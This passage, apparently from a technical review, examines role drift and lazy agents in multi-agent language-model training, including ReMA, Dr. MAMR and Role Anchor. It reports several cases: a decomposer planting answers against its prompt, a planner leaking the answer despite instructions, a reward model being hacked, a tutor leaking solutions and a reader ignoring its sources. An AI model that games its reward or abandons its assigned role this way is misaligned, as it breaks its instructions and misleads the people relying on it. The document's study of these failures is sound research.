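In manager-worker designs, one rule defines the reward for every possible subtask. The manager sends the worker a goal, usually a list of numbers, and the worker is rewarded for achieving it. The manager learns from the task reward.

Klissarov and colleagues describe two well-known versions. In FeUdal Networks (2017), the goal is a direction, and the worker's reward measures how closely the agent's recent movement matches it. In HIRO (2018), the goal is a desired change of state, and the worker's reward is

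−‖*s* + *g* − *s*′‖,

where *s* is the state before the step, *g* is the goal and *s*′ is the state after the step. If the goal is "three metres east", the reward is 0 when the agent is at that spot and falls by 1 for every metre between them.

The goal therefore has a stated meaning from the start, but the worker's response to it changes as the worker learns. Suppose the manager sends "three metres east" early in training, and the worker, which can barely walk, ends up one metre to the north. The manager's stored experience links this goal with a move north and no reward. Later the worker learns to walk, and the same goal takes the agent east to a reward. The old record still counts against the goal, although the worker no longer behaves that way.

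HIRO deals with this by relabelling past goals. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the original goal with one that would make the current worker likely to take the recorded actions. In this case the new goal might be "one metre north". The corrected record then pairs "one metre north" with a move north and no reward. That is accurate for the current worker, so the manager can keep learning from old experience.

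Relabelling corrects the manager's records but not the worker's behaviour. A worker might learn to go north whenever the goal is "east". Relabelling would then attach the goal "east" to records of northward movement, and the manager would learn to send "east" whenever going north was useful. The agent could reach every destination with its goals misnamed, much as the car could stop correctly with its two detectors swapped. In HIRO, the worker's own reward discourages this, because going north when the goal is "east" lowers that reward even if the agent as a whole succeeds.

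## Training a team on one shared reward

In HIRO, the worker has its own reward for reaching the manager's goals. In many teams of agents, the only reward is for the team's result, such as a goal in football or a correct answer to a maths problem, and every member receives it. The reward doesn't depend on who did the work, so a team can do well even if one member does almost nothing.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a "lazy agent" problem in teams trained on one shared reward. In their example, a two-player football team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. It then gets no practice and can't catch up.

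In their experiments, laziness appeared when one central learner chose the actions of both agents. When the agents learned separately, one could be rewarded for something its teammate had done out of sight. Sunehag and colleagues instead gave each agent a value that depended only on its own observations and actions, and trained the sum of these values on the team's reward. This worked much better than either alternative on a range of two-player maze tasks. But the training corrects only the sum, so, as with the food and safety modules, an agent's value need not measure its own contribution.

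### One network for several agents

Designers often run all the agents on the same network weights, which leaves fewer parameters to train and lets every agent learn from the others' experience. The agents then respond identically to identical inputs. Sunehag and colleagues call this *agent invariance*, meaning that if two agents swap everything they have observed, they also swap actions. Two robots that meet at a narrow door with the same view will both go or both wait, unless the policy includes randomness.

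Agent invariance helps prevent laziness, because if both footballers left the ball to their teammate, as the weaker one does, the team would score no goals. But it also prevents the agents from dividing the work when they see the same thing. For tasks that need specialists, Sunehag and colleagues add an identity label to each agent's input so that the shared network can learn a different policy for each label.

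The label identifies which agent is acting, but not what that agent's job is. It also makes laziness possible again, since the network can now learn to have agent 2 do nothing.

### Roles that get their names after training

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lets roles develop during training. Its experiments use battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. A role is a point in a three-dimensional space. One network computes this point, with some randomness, from the agent's current observation, and another turns it into the weights of the agent's policy.

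Two extra training terms connect these points to behaviour. One makes an agent's role predictable from what the agent has done so far. The other applies to every pair of agents and favours solutions in which either one agent's behaviour fits the other's role or the two behave differently.

In one battle, the team had a healer and two types of soldier. The roles were random at first. After six million training steps, the healer's role had moved away from the others and the team had begun to win. The roles of the two types of soldier separated later, and the team improved further. Without the two extra terms, the team never won this battle.

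In another battle, ten identical soldiers changed roles during the fight. Their roles depended at first on their position and later on their remaining health, and the healthiest soldiers moved forward to draw fire. An observer could call that role "shield", but only after watching what the soldiers did.

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines a role as a set of permitted actions and a policy for choosing among them. RODE first learns to predict the effects of each action, then groups actions with similar effects. On a map with 24 identical enemies, it found three groups: attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. A selector assigns each agent a group for several steps at a time, limiting the agent to that group's actions.

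RODE had the best results on 10 of 14 maps, and most of the benefit came from restricting the actions. When the researchers assigned actions to roles at random, RODE did no better than QMIX, a standard method without roles.

An agent in the "moving away" role can't attack, so the restriction guarantees part of the role. A designer could do the same with roles fixed in advance, for example by giving a scout no weapons. The guarantee is limited, though, because an agent that may only attack can still attack the wrong enemy.

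ROMA measures whether a role can be identified from behaviour, and RODE groups actions by their effects. Neither method checks behaviour against a description of the role written beforehand, so a designer who needs a planner and a solver has no assurance that either will emerge.

### Different agents, possibly in the wrong roles

Researchers can measure how much the members of a team differ. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) computes a behavioural distance between each pair of agents and combines the distances into one number for the team. ROMA learns its own measure of dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the battle with the healer, dissimilarity averaged about 0.96 between agents of different unit types and 0.08 between agents of the same type.

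These numbers show that agents have specialised, but not that each one does its assigned job. If a planner and a solver swap jobs, the distance between them stays the same. A lazy agent can increase the team's diversity, since an agent that never acts behaves very differently from one that always does. A low score is more informative when the roles are supposed to differ, because if the planner and the solver behave identically, at least one isn't filling its role.

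### A planner and a reasoner on the same weights

Teams of language models often have roles fixed in advance. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs a *meta-thinking agent*, which plans and monitors the work, with a *reasoning agent*, which carries out the detailed steps. In the multi-turn version, both agents share the same weights and differ only in their system prompts (standing instructions). These prompts work like Sunehag and colleagues' identity labels, but also describe each agent's job.

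In each turn, the meta-thinking agent writes a message and the reasoning agent replies. The exchange ends after the meta-thinking agent writes a finishing tag, and the reward depends on the final answer. In one setup, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%. With other limits on the number and length of turns, the agents produced long repetitions or blank replies.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the meta-thinking agent in ReMA often ended up doing nearly all the reasoning, while the reasoning agent returned blanks, or summarised or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written.

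In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply, the meta-thinking agent ended the exchange, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. After the researchers corrected the training method, the meta-thinking agent asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoning agent found both pairs and the right answer.

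Zhang and colleagues were surprised to see laziness in agents that take turns. They had expected training to discourage blank replies, because a blank reply leaves the next agent with less to work with.

### Measuring influence by hiding a message

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each message affects the next one. They block the model's attention to every word of the message and compare the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

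D = Σ P(*w*) log(P(*w*)/Q(*w*)),

where P(*w*) is the probability of word *w* when the message is visible and Q(*w*) is its probability when the message is hidden.

Suppose only two next words are possible. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the message visible, and 0.5 each with it hidden, the divergence is about 0.37. If hiding the message changes nothing, the divergence is 0. The measure can detect copied messages as well as blank ones, because the model can still read the original when the copy is hidden.

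Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew. A prompt that told the reasoning agent never to give blank or trivial replies narrowed the gap, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

Zhang and colleagues also link laziness to lower accuracy, but the evidence is weaker. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the score was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after ReMA's training and 75.6% with the stricter prompt. The drop after ReMA's training is only three problems, which could easily be chance.

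It is also unclear which systems produced these scores. The 74.4% matches the score Wan and colleagues report for a simpler version of ReMA, with a single turn and two separate copies of the model. The 75.0% matches their score for one untrained model working alone. If Zhang and colleagues reused these figures, the comparison does not measure how training affects the team with several turns.

### Why training might favour short exchanges

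Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to a detail of the training method. ReMA with several turns uses a form of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and training compares each attempt with the group's average. To keep long exchanges from counting too heavily, the method divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns:

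*g* = *Z*/*T*,

where *Z* is the turn's contribution before the division, *T* is the number of turns and *g* is what remains for the update.

Their Theorem 1 compares two exchanges with the same beginning and the same final reward. Suppose the reasoning agent can either copy the plan, which ends the exchange at two turns, or question it, which extends the exchange to six. Both exchanges reach the right answer. If *Z* is the same size in both, the copied reply gets a weight of 1/2 and the question gets 1/6, so *Z* must be three times as large in the longer exchange to have the same effect. In general, the shorter exchange has the larger effect unless *Z* is greater in the longer one by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths.

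This explains why training reinforces a short correct exchange more strongly than a long one where the two diverge. When both answers are wrong, Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that training penalises the shorter exchange more, although they claim the opposite. The theorem compares only the sizes of the updates, which are larger for shorter exchanges whether the answer is right or wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is weighted by 1/2 after two turns and by 1/6 after six.

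Training therefore favours short exchanges among successful attempts and long ones among failed attempts. If short and long exchanges were equally accurate, these effects would tend to cancel, because GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average. The theorem does not prove that training pushes towards short exchanges overall.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence linking laziness to shorter exchanges. In the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others. This fits their explanation, but a blank reply may also give the meta-thinking agent less reason to continue.

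Laziness can have other causes too. In a single-turn experiment by Wan and colleagues, the meta-thinking agent could break up the problem, rewrite it or pass on an empty instruction. A pair of models with one billion parameters each soon settled on the empty instruction, which avoided penalties for bad formatting. A pair with eight billion parameters learned to adapt its choice to the problem's difficulty. Dividing by the number of turns can't explain why the smaller meta-thinking agent became lazy here.

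### The correction and its results

Zhang and colleagues make three changes and call the result Dr. MAMR. They stop dividing by the number of turns. They add a bonus for messages that influence the next message, and average it over messages with nearly the same meaning so that it depends less on wording. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

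Anyone who implements the bonus should check its sign. The published formula takes the log-probability of the next message with the earlier message hidden and subtracts its log-probability with the earlier message visible. This difference is negative when the earlier message makes the next one more likely, so the formula as printed would favour messages with little influence. The sign is probably a misprint, since the influence of both agents rose during training with the corrected method.

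The table shows average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of model.

| Model size | Before training | Single agent, trained | ReMA | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.63 | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 50.24 | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 55.41 | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

At all three model sizes, ReMA did worse than a single trained agent and the corrected method did better. Because the ordering was the same each time, chance is a less likely explanation here than it is for the three problems on MATH500. The corrected method was also more stable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, while the corrected method kept working.

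The size of the improvement is less certain. Two of the benchmarks appear to have only 30 and 40 problems, judging by the steps between their scores, but they count as much as the larger ones. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the corrected method solved one more problem than the single agent on the smaller test and three more on the other. Those four problems account for almost half of its 3.35-point lead.

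How ReMA compares with a single agent also depends on the study. Wan and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same seven benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues, but used different training problems and a different learning algorithm. Their single-turn ReMA averaged 53.09, and their trained single agent averaged 50.48. Four of the seven ReMA scores in Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion comparison are identical to scores from that single-turn version, so the doubt about the MATH500 figures applies here too.

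Zhang and colleagues also removed each change in turn and tested the 7-billion model on four of the benchmarks. These are the averages:

| System | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Single agent, trained | 46.2 |
| Corrected method | 50.0 |
| Corrected method, still dividing by turns | 45.0 |
| Corrected method, no influence bonus | 43.6 |
| Corrected method, no restarts | 47.2 |

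Removing either the influence bonus or the change to the division makes the team fall behind the single agent. Removing restarts shrinks the team's lead from 3.8 points to about 1. Restarts help the reasoning agent recover from its own mistakes, so part of the full method's lead may have little to do with laziness. Zhang and colleagues also prepared the model with example conversations that contained restarts, and the single agent apparently did not receive these examples.

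Zhang and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, using a separate model to grade each turn, but training collapsed after only 30 steps. They attribute this to *reward hacking*, in which a system finds ways to earn high grades without doing the intended work. A separate reward for each part therefore helps only if the reward is hard to exploit.

More recent work describes similar problems in larger teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists lazy agents among five recurring failures. Another is "pseudo-parallelism", in which a coordinating model earns a bonus for running agents in parallel, so it creates sub-agents that, like the reasoning agent with its blank replies, do no useful work.

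*Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*, by Park, Kang and Kwon, studies a different fault. Each agent sees only part of the task, and decisions that seem reasonable to each of them gradually lead the team to work towards incompatible ends. Training a coordinator to give the agents a shared picture of the situation reduced this drift. The method addresses whether the agents' ends are compatible, which they could be even if one agent were doing another's job.

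### Active agents that trade roles

The influence measure has a similar limit, because it shows that a message had an effect but not that the agent that wrote it did its assigned job. For example, the decomposer that writes answers into its questions strongly influences the solver. A false claim can also change the next message more than a true one if the other agent has to correct it.

An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows how two active agents can move away from their roles. The researchers rewarded the meta-thinking agent when the reasoning agent gave consistent answers, hoping this would encourage clearer plans. The reward was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. If three of four replies agreed, it was 0.75, whether or not that answer was correct.

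A meta-thinking agent can raise this reward by giving the reasoning agent an answer to repeat. Wan and colleagues found that it often included the final answer, even though it was prompted not to. They had also added a penalty for using the format that marks final answers, but an answer in ordinary text would presumably not have triggered it.

The reasoning agent, meanwhile, began to check the solutions it received. A typical sentence saying it would go through the solution to make sure it was correct became 30 times as common as under the original reward. Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal, with the planner solving the problem and the solver checking the result. Neither agent was lazy, and measuring influence alone would not reveal that they had switched roles.

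## Training a language-model pipeline on its final answers

When Wan and colleagues rewarded consistent replies instead of correct ones, their planner and solver switched roles. Cao and colleagues tested whether roles also drift when the reward is a correct final answer. They trained two pipelines of language models and measured how well the modules kept to their roles, separately from final accuracy.

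### The two pipelines

The first pipeline answers multi-step questions from the MuSiQue-Ans dataset. A decomposer with 7 billion parameters receives the question and some passages that contain the evidence, and has to split the question into two to four simpler ones. A solver with only 0.5 billion parameters then answers these in order. The decomposer's prompt uses the example of finding the population of the country where Mount Everest is. The sub-questions should be "In which country is Mount Everest located?" and "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer. The prompt warns against writing "What is the population of Nepal?", because the decomposer would then have answered the first sub-question itself.

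The second pipeline answers yes/no questions from the HotpotQA dataset. A query generator turns the question into a search query, a fixed word-matching program fetches a passage from Wikipedia, and a reader answers. The query generator and the reader each have 3 billion parameters. The reader's prompt tells it to use the retrieved passages, to point out when they don't support an answer, and not to rely on outside knowledge that conflicts with them.

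All the models belong to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Each trainable module had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, so training one module did not change another's weights. Cao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for ten epochs (passes through the training questions) and repeated it with three random seeds. Before this, they trained the reader pipeline on examples for three epochs, while the decomposer pipeline started from the public models.

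### Why shortcuts earn more reward

As in ReMA's training, the method compares several attempts at the same question, and the decomposer makes four. Suppose that in one attempt the decomposer writes "Nepal" in the second sub-question and the final answer is right. In the other three it writes "#1", and the solver makes a mistake. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Training makes the first attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75. It makes each of the others less likely, with a weight of −0.25, even though the decomposer kept to its role in them and the mistakes were the solver's.

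If the solver could handle the abstract sub-questions, all four attempts would earn 1 and training would not favour any of them. The pressure to plant answers therefore comes largely from the solver's weakness. Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver partly because real systems often pair a capable planner with a cheaper model, and partly to increase this pressure. Drift may be much weaker in a pipeline with more evenly matched models.

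The search program sometimes fetches the wrong passage. A reader that keeps to its role then replies that the passage doesn't support an answer, and gets no reward. If it answers from memory instead, it is often right, and even a blind guess is right about half the time.

After training, the reader pipeline's accuracy was 0.447, lower than always guessing would have given, presumably because the reader often declined to answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from declining less often rather than from recalling more facts.

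### What happened to the roles

Training on final answers raised the decomposer pipeline's accuracy from 0.24 to 0.55. Over the same ten epochs, the share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60. Most of the increase came after epoch 4, when the share tripled within one epoch. The share rose by a factor of two to five with each of the three seeds.

These planted answers include answers to intermediate steps. In one example, the question is which other county borders the one containing Imperial, Texas. The decomposer wrote "Pecos County" in its second and third sub-questions instead of "#1". Both count as planted answers, although the solver still had to find the neighbouring county. The 0.60 therefore combines cases where the decomposer did one step of the solver's work with cases where it supplied the final answer and the solver only had to copy it. Both kinds break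 the rule in the prompt.

To test the reader, Cao and colleagues swapped the supporting passage for one that implied the opposite answer. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows the passage should change its answer from yes to no. Before reinforcement learning, the reader gave the answer implied by the altered passage 86% of the time. This share fell gradually during training, to 54% according to the paper's text or 58.9% at epoch 9 according to its results table. Both figures are not far above 50.6%, the score for a reader that ignores the passage.

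A passage swap detects drift only if the designer wants the passage to override the model's memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a reader to fall back on memory when a passage seems unreliable. The swap test would count it as a failure when this reader correctly ignored a wrong passage. When half the training passages were wrong, the reader answered 43.9% of questions correctly despite a wrong passage, compared with 26.9% for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With correct passages it did slightly worse, 75.1% against 77.6%.

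Cao and colleagues also gave the reader unrelated passages after training on final answers. It still answered 18.7% of questions correctly, which they take as confirmation that it had learned to answer from memory. But the public model, before any of this training, scored 20.5% on the same test with the same prompt. To show that reinforcement learning increased the reader's use of memory, they would also need its score on this test from just before that stage began.

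They report no test of the query generator's role, which training could also change. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size to write search queries and rewarded it for finding the right documents. The model put answer information from its memory into 41.5% of its queries on one dataset, 22.1% on another and 4.6% on a third. Jiang and colleagues consider this a useful adaptation, which it is if the designer only wants the documents. But in a pipeline meant to answer from evidence, a query containing a wrong guess could retrieve passages that seem to support the guess. A reader that followed those passages faithfully would still pass the swap test.

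### Role Anchor, step by step

*Role Anchor*, the remedy that Cao and colleagues propose, doesn't search for planted answers. It measures how the role prompt changes the model's predictions for the next word, or word fragment, and penalises changes in that effect during training. This requires running the model twice on the same text, once with the role prompt and once with a neutral prompt that omits the instructions under study. For each possible next word *w*, the effect of the role prompt is

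*u*(*w*) = log P(*w* | role prompt) − log P(*w* | neutral prompt).

A positive *u* means that the role prompt makes the word more likely. Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and only three next words are possible. Before training, the probabilities might be:

| Next word | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | *u* | Centred *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
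| Nepal | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 | −0.92 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | −0.23 |

The last column subtracts the average *u*, which is −0.46. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning supplies these values throughout training, and the penalty is

*L* = the average of (centred *u* now − centred *u* before)²,

taken over the candidate words and over all positions in the text. Training then maximises the reward minus λ*L*, where λ is the strength of the anchor. In the experiments, the candidates at each position were the five most likely words under the current model.

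Suppose the decomposer drifts until, under both prompts, it gives "Nepal" a probability of 0.7, "#1" 0.2 and "the" 0.1. The role prompt no longer has any effect, so every *u* is 0 and the penalty is (1.16² + 0.92² + 0.23²)/3, or about 0.75.

Centring avoids penalising some kinds of improvement. Suppose the model gets better at decomposing even with the neutral prompt, which now gives "#1" a probability of 0.7, "Nepal" 0.2 and "the" 0.1. The role prompt still doubles the weight of "#1", quarters that of "Nepal" and halves that of "the". Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03. This rescaling lowers all three values of *u* by 0.405, although the role prompt favours and discourages the same words as before. Centring removes this shared shift, so the penalty is 0. Without centring, it would be 0.405², or about 0.16.

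### What the penalty allows and what it discourages

By Proposition 1 in the paper, the penalty is zero exactly when every *u* equals its old value plus a constant that is the same for all words at that position. The model's predictions under the neutral prompt can change freely. Cao and colleagues present this as room for the module to improve, but it also allows drift. If the neutral prompt came to give "Nepal" a probability of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, the same reweighting would give "Nepal" 0.91 under the role prompt. The decomposer would then usually insert the answer, yet the penalty would be zero. This didn't happen in the experiments, but the proposition doesn't rule it out.

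The penalty can also discourage a module from keeping to its role more strictly. Suppose the neutral probabilities stay as they were in the table, but the role prompt now gives "#1" 0.89, "Nepal" 0.01 and "the" 0.1. The decomposer inserts the answer a tenth as often as before, but the penalty is 1.24, higher than the 0.75 for losing the role prompt's effect altogether. Cao and colleagues think training should rarely strengthen the prompt's effect far beyond its original size, but a designer whose prompt worked poorly at first might want training to do so.

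The anchor is therefore only as good as the role prompt was before training. In a check on the public models, the role prompt did help, but only moderately:

| Test before training | Role prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions containing an answer | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Reader follows the altered passage | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Reader is right despite an unrelated passage | 20.5% | 27.2% |

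The check used the public model, but the anchor in the reader's later training used the version already trained on examples. The role prompt may have affected that version differently.

The decomposer's neutral prompt isn't fully neutral either, since, like the role prompt, it tells the model to split the question and to write "#1" for an earlier answer. The role prompt mainly adds a worked example and the warning about Nepal. The anchor thus preserved the effect of an instruction against the shortcut that training later favoured. This may be why it worked well, but the designer had to foresee the shortcut. Cao and colleagues say the anchor works without a test designed for each task, although their check before training relies on such tests.

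### Effect and cost

| | Trained on final answers | Trained with Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposer pipeline** | | |
| Final accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Sub-questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Accuracy with no passages | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| **Reader pipeline** | | |
| Final accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader follows the altered passage | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Reader is right despite an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |

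*Averages over three seeds at epoch 9.*

With the anchor, both roles stayed close to where they had been before reinforcement learning. Accuracy without passages was low in both versions of the decomposer pipeline, so the unanchored decomposer must have taken most of its planted answers from the passages rather than from memory.

The anchor lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points in the reader pipeline, or about 12 of the 176 test questions, and by 25.3 points in the decomposer pipeline, or about 51 of 200 questions. Training improved the decomposer pipeline by 31.0 points without the anchor but by only 5.7 points with it.

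Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain disappeared, plus or minus 19%, averaged over the seeds. Dividing the average loss by the average gain gives 82%. Taken literally, the reported range is 67% to 105%, so with three seeds it is uncertain whether the anchored pipeline kept a third of the gain or none of it.

In the reader pipeline, with a weak anchor (λ = 0.02), the reader followed 90% of altered passages, up from 75%, and final accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. Stronger anchors lowered accuracy again. This would be a good result, since a weak anchor would improve both the reader's accuracy and how well it performs its role.

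The figures without an anchor don't match those in the main experiment. Accuracy was 34% in this comparison and 44.7% in the main one, and the reader followed 75% of the altered passages instead of 58.9%. Cao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The 10.7-point gap in accuracy is larger than the 6.7-point drop reported for the anchor, so it remains unclear whether the anchor makes this pipeline less accurate.

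In the decomposer pipeline, stronger anchors almost always led to fewer planted answers. Accuracy fell at strengths between 0.10 and 0.50, then partly recovered to 0.35 at 1.00. The main experiment, also at strength 1.00, had an accuracy of 0.297.

The anchor made training runs roughly a fifth longer. It also requires access to the module's trainable weights and word probabilities, so a designer can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

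### The direction of the weight changes

Cao and colleagues tested whether the anchor simply slows learning by recording how each module's adapter weights changed in every epoch. They measured the cosine between successive changes, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Without the anchor, the decomposer's cosine rose from 0.23 to 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5, about when planted answers became common. With the anchor, it was about 0.07. In the reader pipeline, the anchor lowered the average cosine from 0.32 to 0.20. They conclude that the reader still had something legitimate to learn, while the decomposer had little left to learn once it could no longer plant answers.

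They then defined a "drift direction" as the average change without the anchor during the epochs of fastest drift. Unanchored changes aligned with this direction, scoring 0.50 for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader, while anchored changes scored −0.06 and 0.006.

The unanchored modules' scores are positive partly because their own changes defined the drift direction. Even five unrelated changes of equal size would each have a cosine of about 0.45 with their average. The near-zero scores for the anchored modules are more informative, but the drift direction reflects everything the unanchored modules learned in those epochs, including any real progress at their roles. A penalty that blocked both drift and progress would also give scores near zero.

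### Does the lost accuracy measure drift?

Cao and colleagues take the 86% to measure how much of the pipeline's improvement depended on the decomposer doing the solver's work. This is plausible, because better sub-questions are of limited help to a solver too weak to answer them. But the penalty applies to every position in the decomposer's text, not only to planted answers. A decomposer that learned to ask better questions could also be penalized if the role prompt's effect on its wording changed as it learned.

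The results at different anchor strengths suggest that some of the lost accuracy has a cause other than dependence on drift. At the highest strength, the decomposer planted fewer answers than at intermediate strengths, but the pipeline was more accurate. If dependence on drift were the only cause, accuracy should not have risen as planted answers became rarer. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong anchor forces the decomposer into a legitimate strategy that it doesn't fully adopt at intermediate strengths. If so, the loss at those strengths overstates the dependence on drift, because training missed a legitimate improvement. The difference could also be due to chance, since accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of about three points even before counting differences between runs.

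A similar experiment with a more direct penalty preserved much more of the gain. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor a simulated student on maths problems. They rewarded the tutor for the student's success and subtracted a penalty if a judging model flagged it for giving away the solution or teaching badly in other ways.

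| Training of the tutor | Rise in student's success, in points | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Student's success only | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| With a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| With a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With a penalty of 0.5, the tutor leaked slightly less often than the untrained one and still kept 19.6 of the 24.9 points that training had added (79%). Role Anchor also held planted answers at their earlier level but kept less than a fifth of the gain.

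The comparison is loose because the student, with 8 billion parameters, could make much better use of a hint than the tiny solver could, and because the tutor could respond to the student's mistakes over several turns. Still, the result shows that training can produce leaks and real improvement together, and that a penalty can remove most of the leaks while keeping most of the improvement.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some loss of performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that, when a model trains on answers a program can check, limiting how far its language drifts also limits its expected reward. The theorem concerns the model's language in general, not the effect of a role prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how much performance is lost with Role Anchor. But it gives some reason to doubt that restricting a model's wording removes only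 the unwanted part of what it learns.

Three experiments that Cao and colleagues do not report could settle much of this. Researchers could replace every planted answer with "#1" before the solver receives it and then train without an anchor. The decomposer could still improve in any other way, so any remaining gain would be a better estimate of legitimate learning. They could also compare Role Anchor with an ordinary penalty for moving away from the original model. If both reduced accuracy equally but only Role Anchor prevented planted answers, that would support the claim that it acts on drift in particular. Finally, they could use a larger solver to measure how much the decomposer can gain when its sub-questions are answerable.

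### Larger models and related systems

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated Role Anchor, including on larger models. There is broader evidence that final-answer rewards can weaken a reader's reliance on its sources. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, summarise the evidence with citations and answer a question. They measured how many of its claims lacked a citation or had one that didn't support them.

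| Training | Accuracy, 7 billion | Unsupported claims, 7 billion | Accuracy, 14 billion | Unsupported claims, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Then on final answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 77.8% | 30.5% |
| Then on supported answers | 75.1% | 4.7% | 78.4% | 4.3% |

Final-answer training roughly doubled the share of unsupported claims at both sizes. In one case the model recommended the right diabetes drug but claimed, without a citation, that it had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The true figure was 14%; 38% was the reduction in deaths from cardiovascular causes.

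When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved texts with texts for other questions, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on final answers lost 5.2 points of accuracy, compared with 8.4 for the version trained on examples. As in the reader pipeline, the model trained on final answers had come to depend less on its sources.

The last row of the table comes from training with a reward that gives credit for a correct answer only if a separate model judges that every claim in the evidence summary has a citation that supports it. There are smaller rewards for relevant searches and well-supported claims, and a small penalty for searching too much. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 16.6 points when it received the wrong texts, so it was using its sources much more. It was no less accurate in normal use. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also reports comparable accuracy on seven question-answering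 benchmarks after adding rewards for faithful reasoning to a search agent. Keeping a reader to its sources therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, although these systems check the support for claims directly instead of preserving the effect of a prompt.

The nearest parallels to the decomposer at larger scale are models that coordinate other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes a failure called "serial collapse" in discussing the training of Kimi, a large model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Early in training, the coordinator earns extra rewards for delegating. As these rewards shrink, it can stop creating sub-agents and do all the work itself. Phasing out the extra rewards in stages reduces the problem.

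*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a coordinator that can also end up answering every question directly if it starts reinforcement learning without first training on examples, because most of its early calls to tools and other agents fail. An engineer can detect both failures by counting the calls. Counting would not reveal a decomposer that puts answers into its questions, because the decomposer still sends the solver a numbered list of them.

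## Assigning roles by prompt, and drift over a long conversation

Many designers assign roles without training the agents. They give each already trained language model a prompt such as "You are the verifier" and let the models work on a task by exchanging messages. Because the weights stay fixed, training on a final-answer reward can't move the agents out of their roles as it did in the pipelines of Cao and colleagues. But an agent can still drift from its own role into another agent's over the course of a conversation.

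Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, suggest that agents drift from their roles because the role prompt stays the same length while the shared conversation grows, so other agents' planning, searching and checking come to fill most of what each agent reads. Suppose each of five agents has a 200-word role prompt and writes 100 words per round. After one round, the role prompt makes up 200 of the 700 words an agent reads, or 29%. After ten rounds, it makes up 200 of 5,200, or about 4%, and 4,000 of the other words come from teammates. Language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a verifier that has read pages of planning may start to plan.

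A model can give a short instruction far more weight than its length suggests, so the arithmetic doesn't prove the point. Maliha and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis. Their pilot data compare turns where agents kept to their roles with turns where they didn't, but don't compare early turns with late ones.

### How often agents leave their roles

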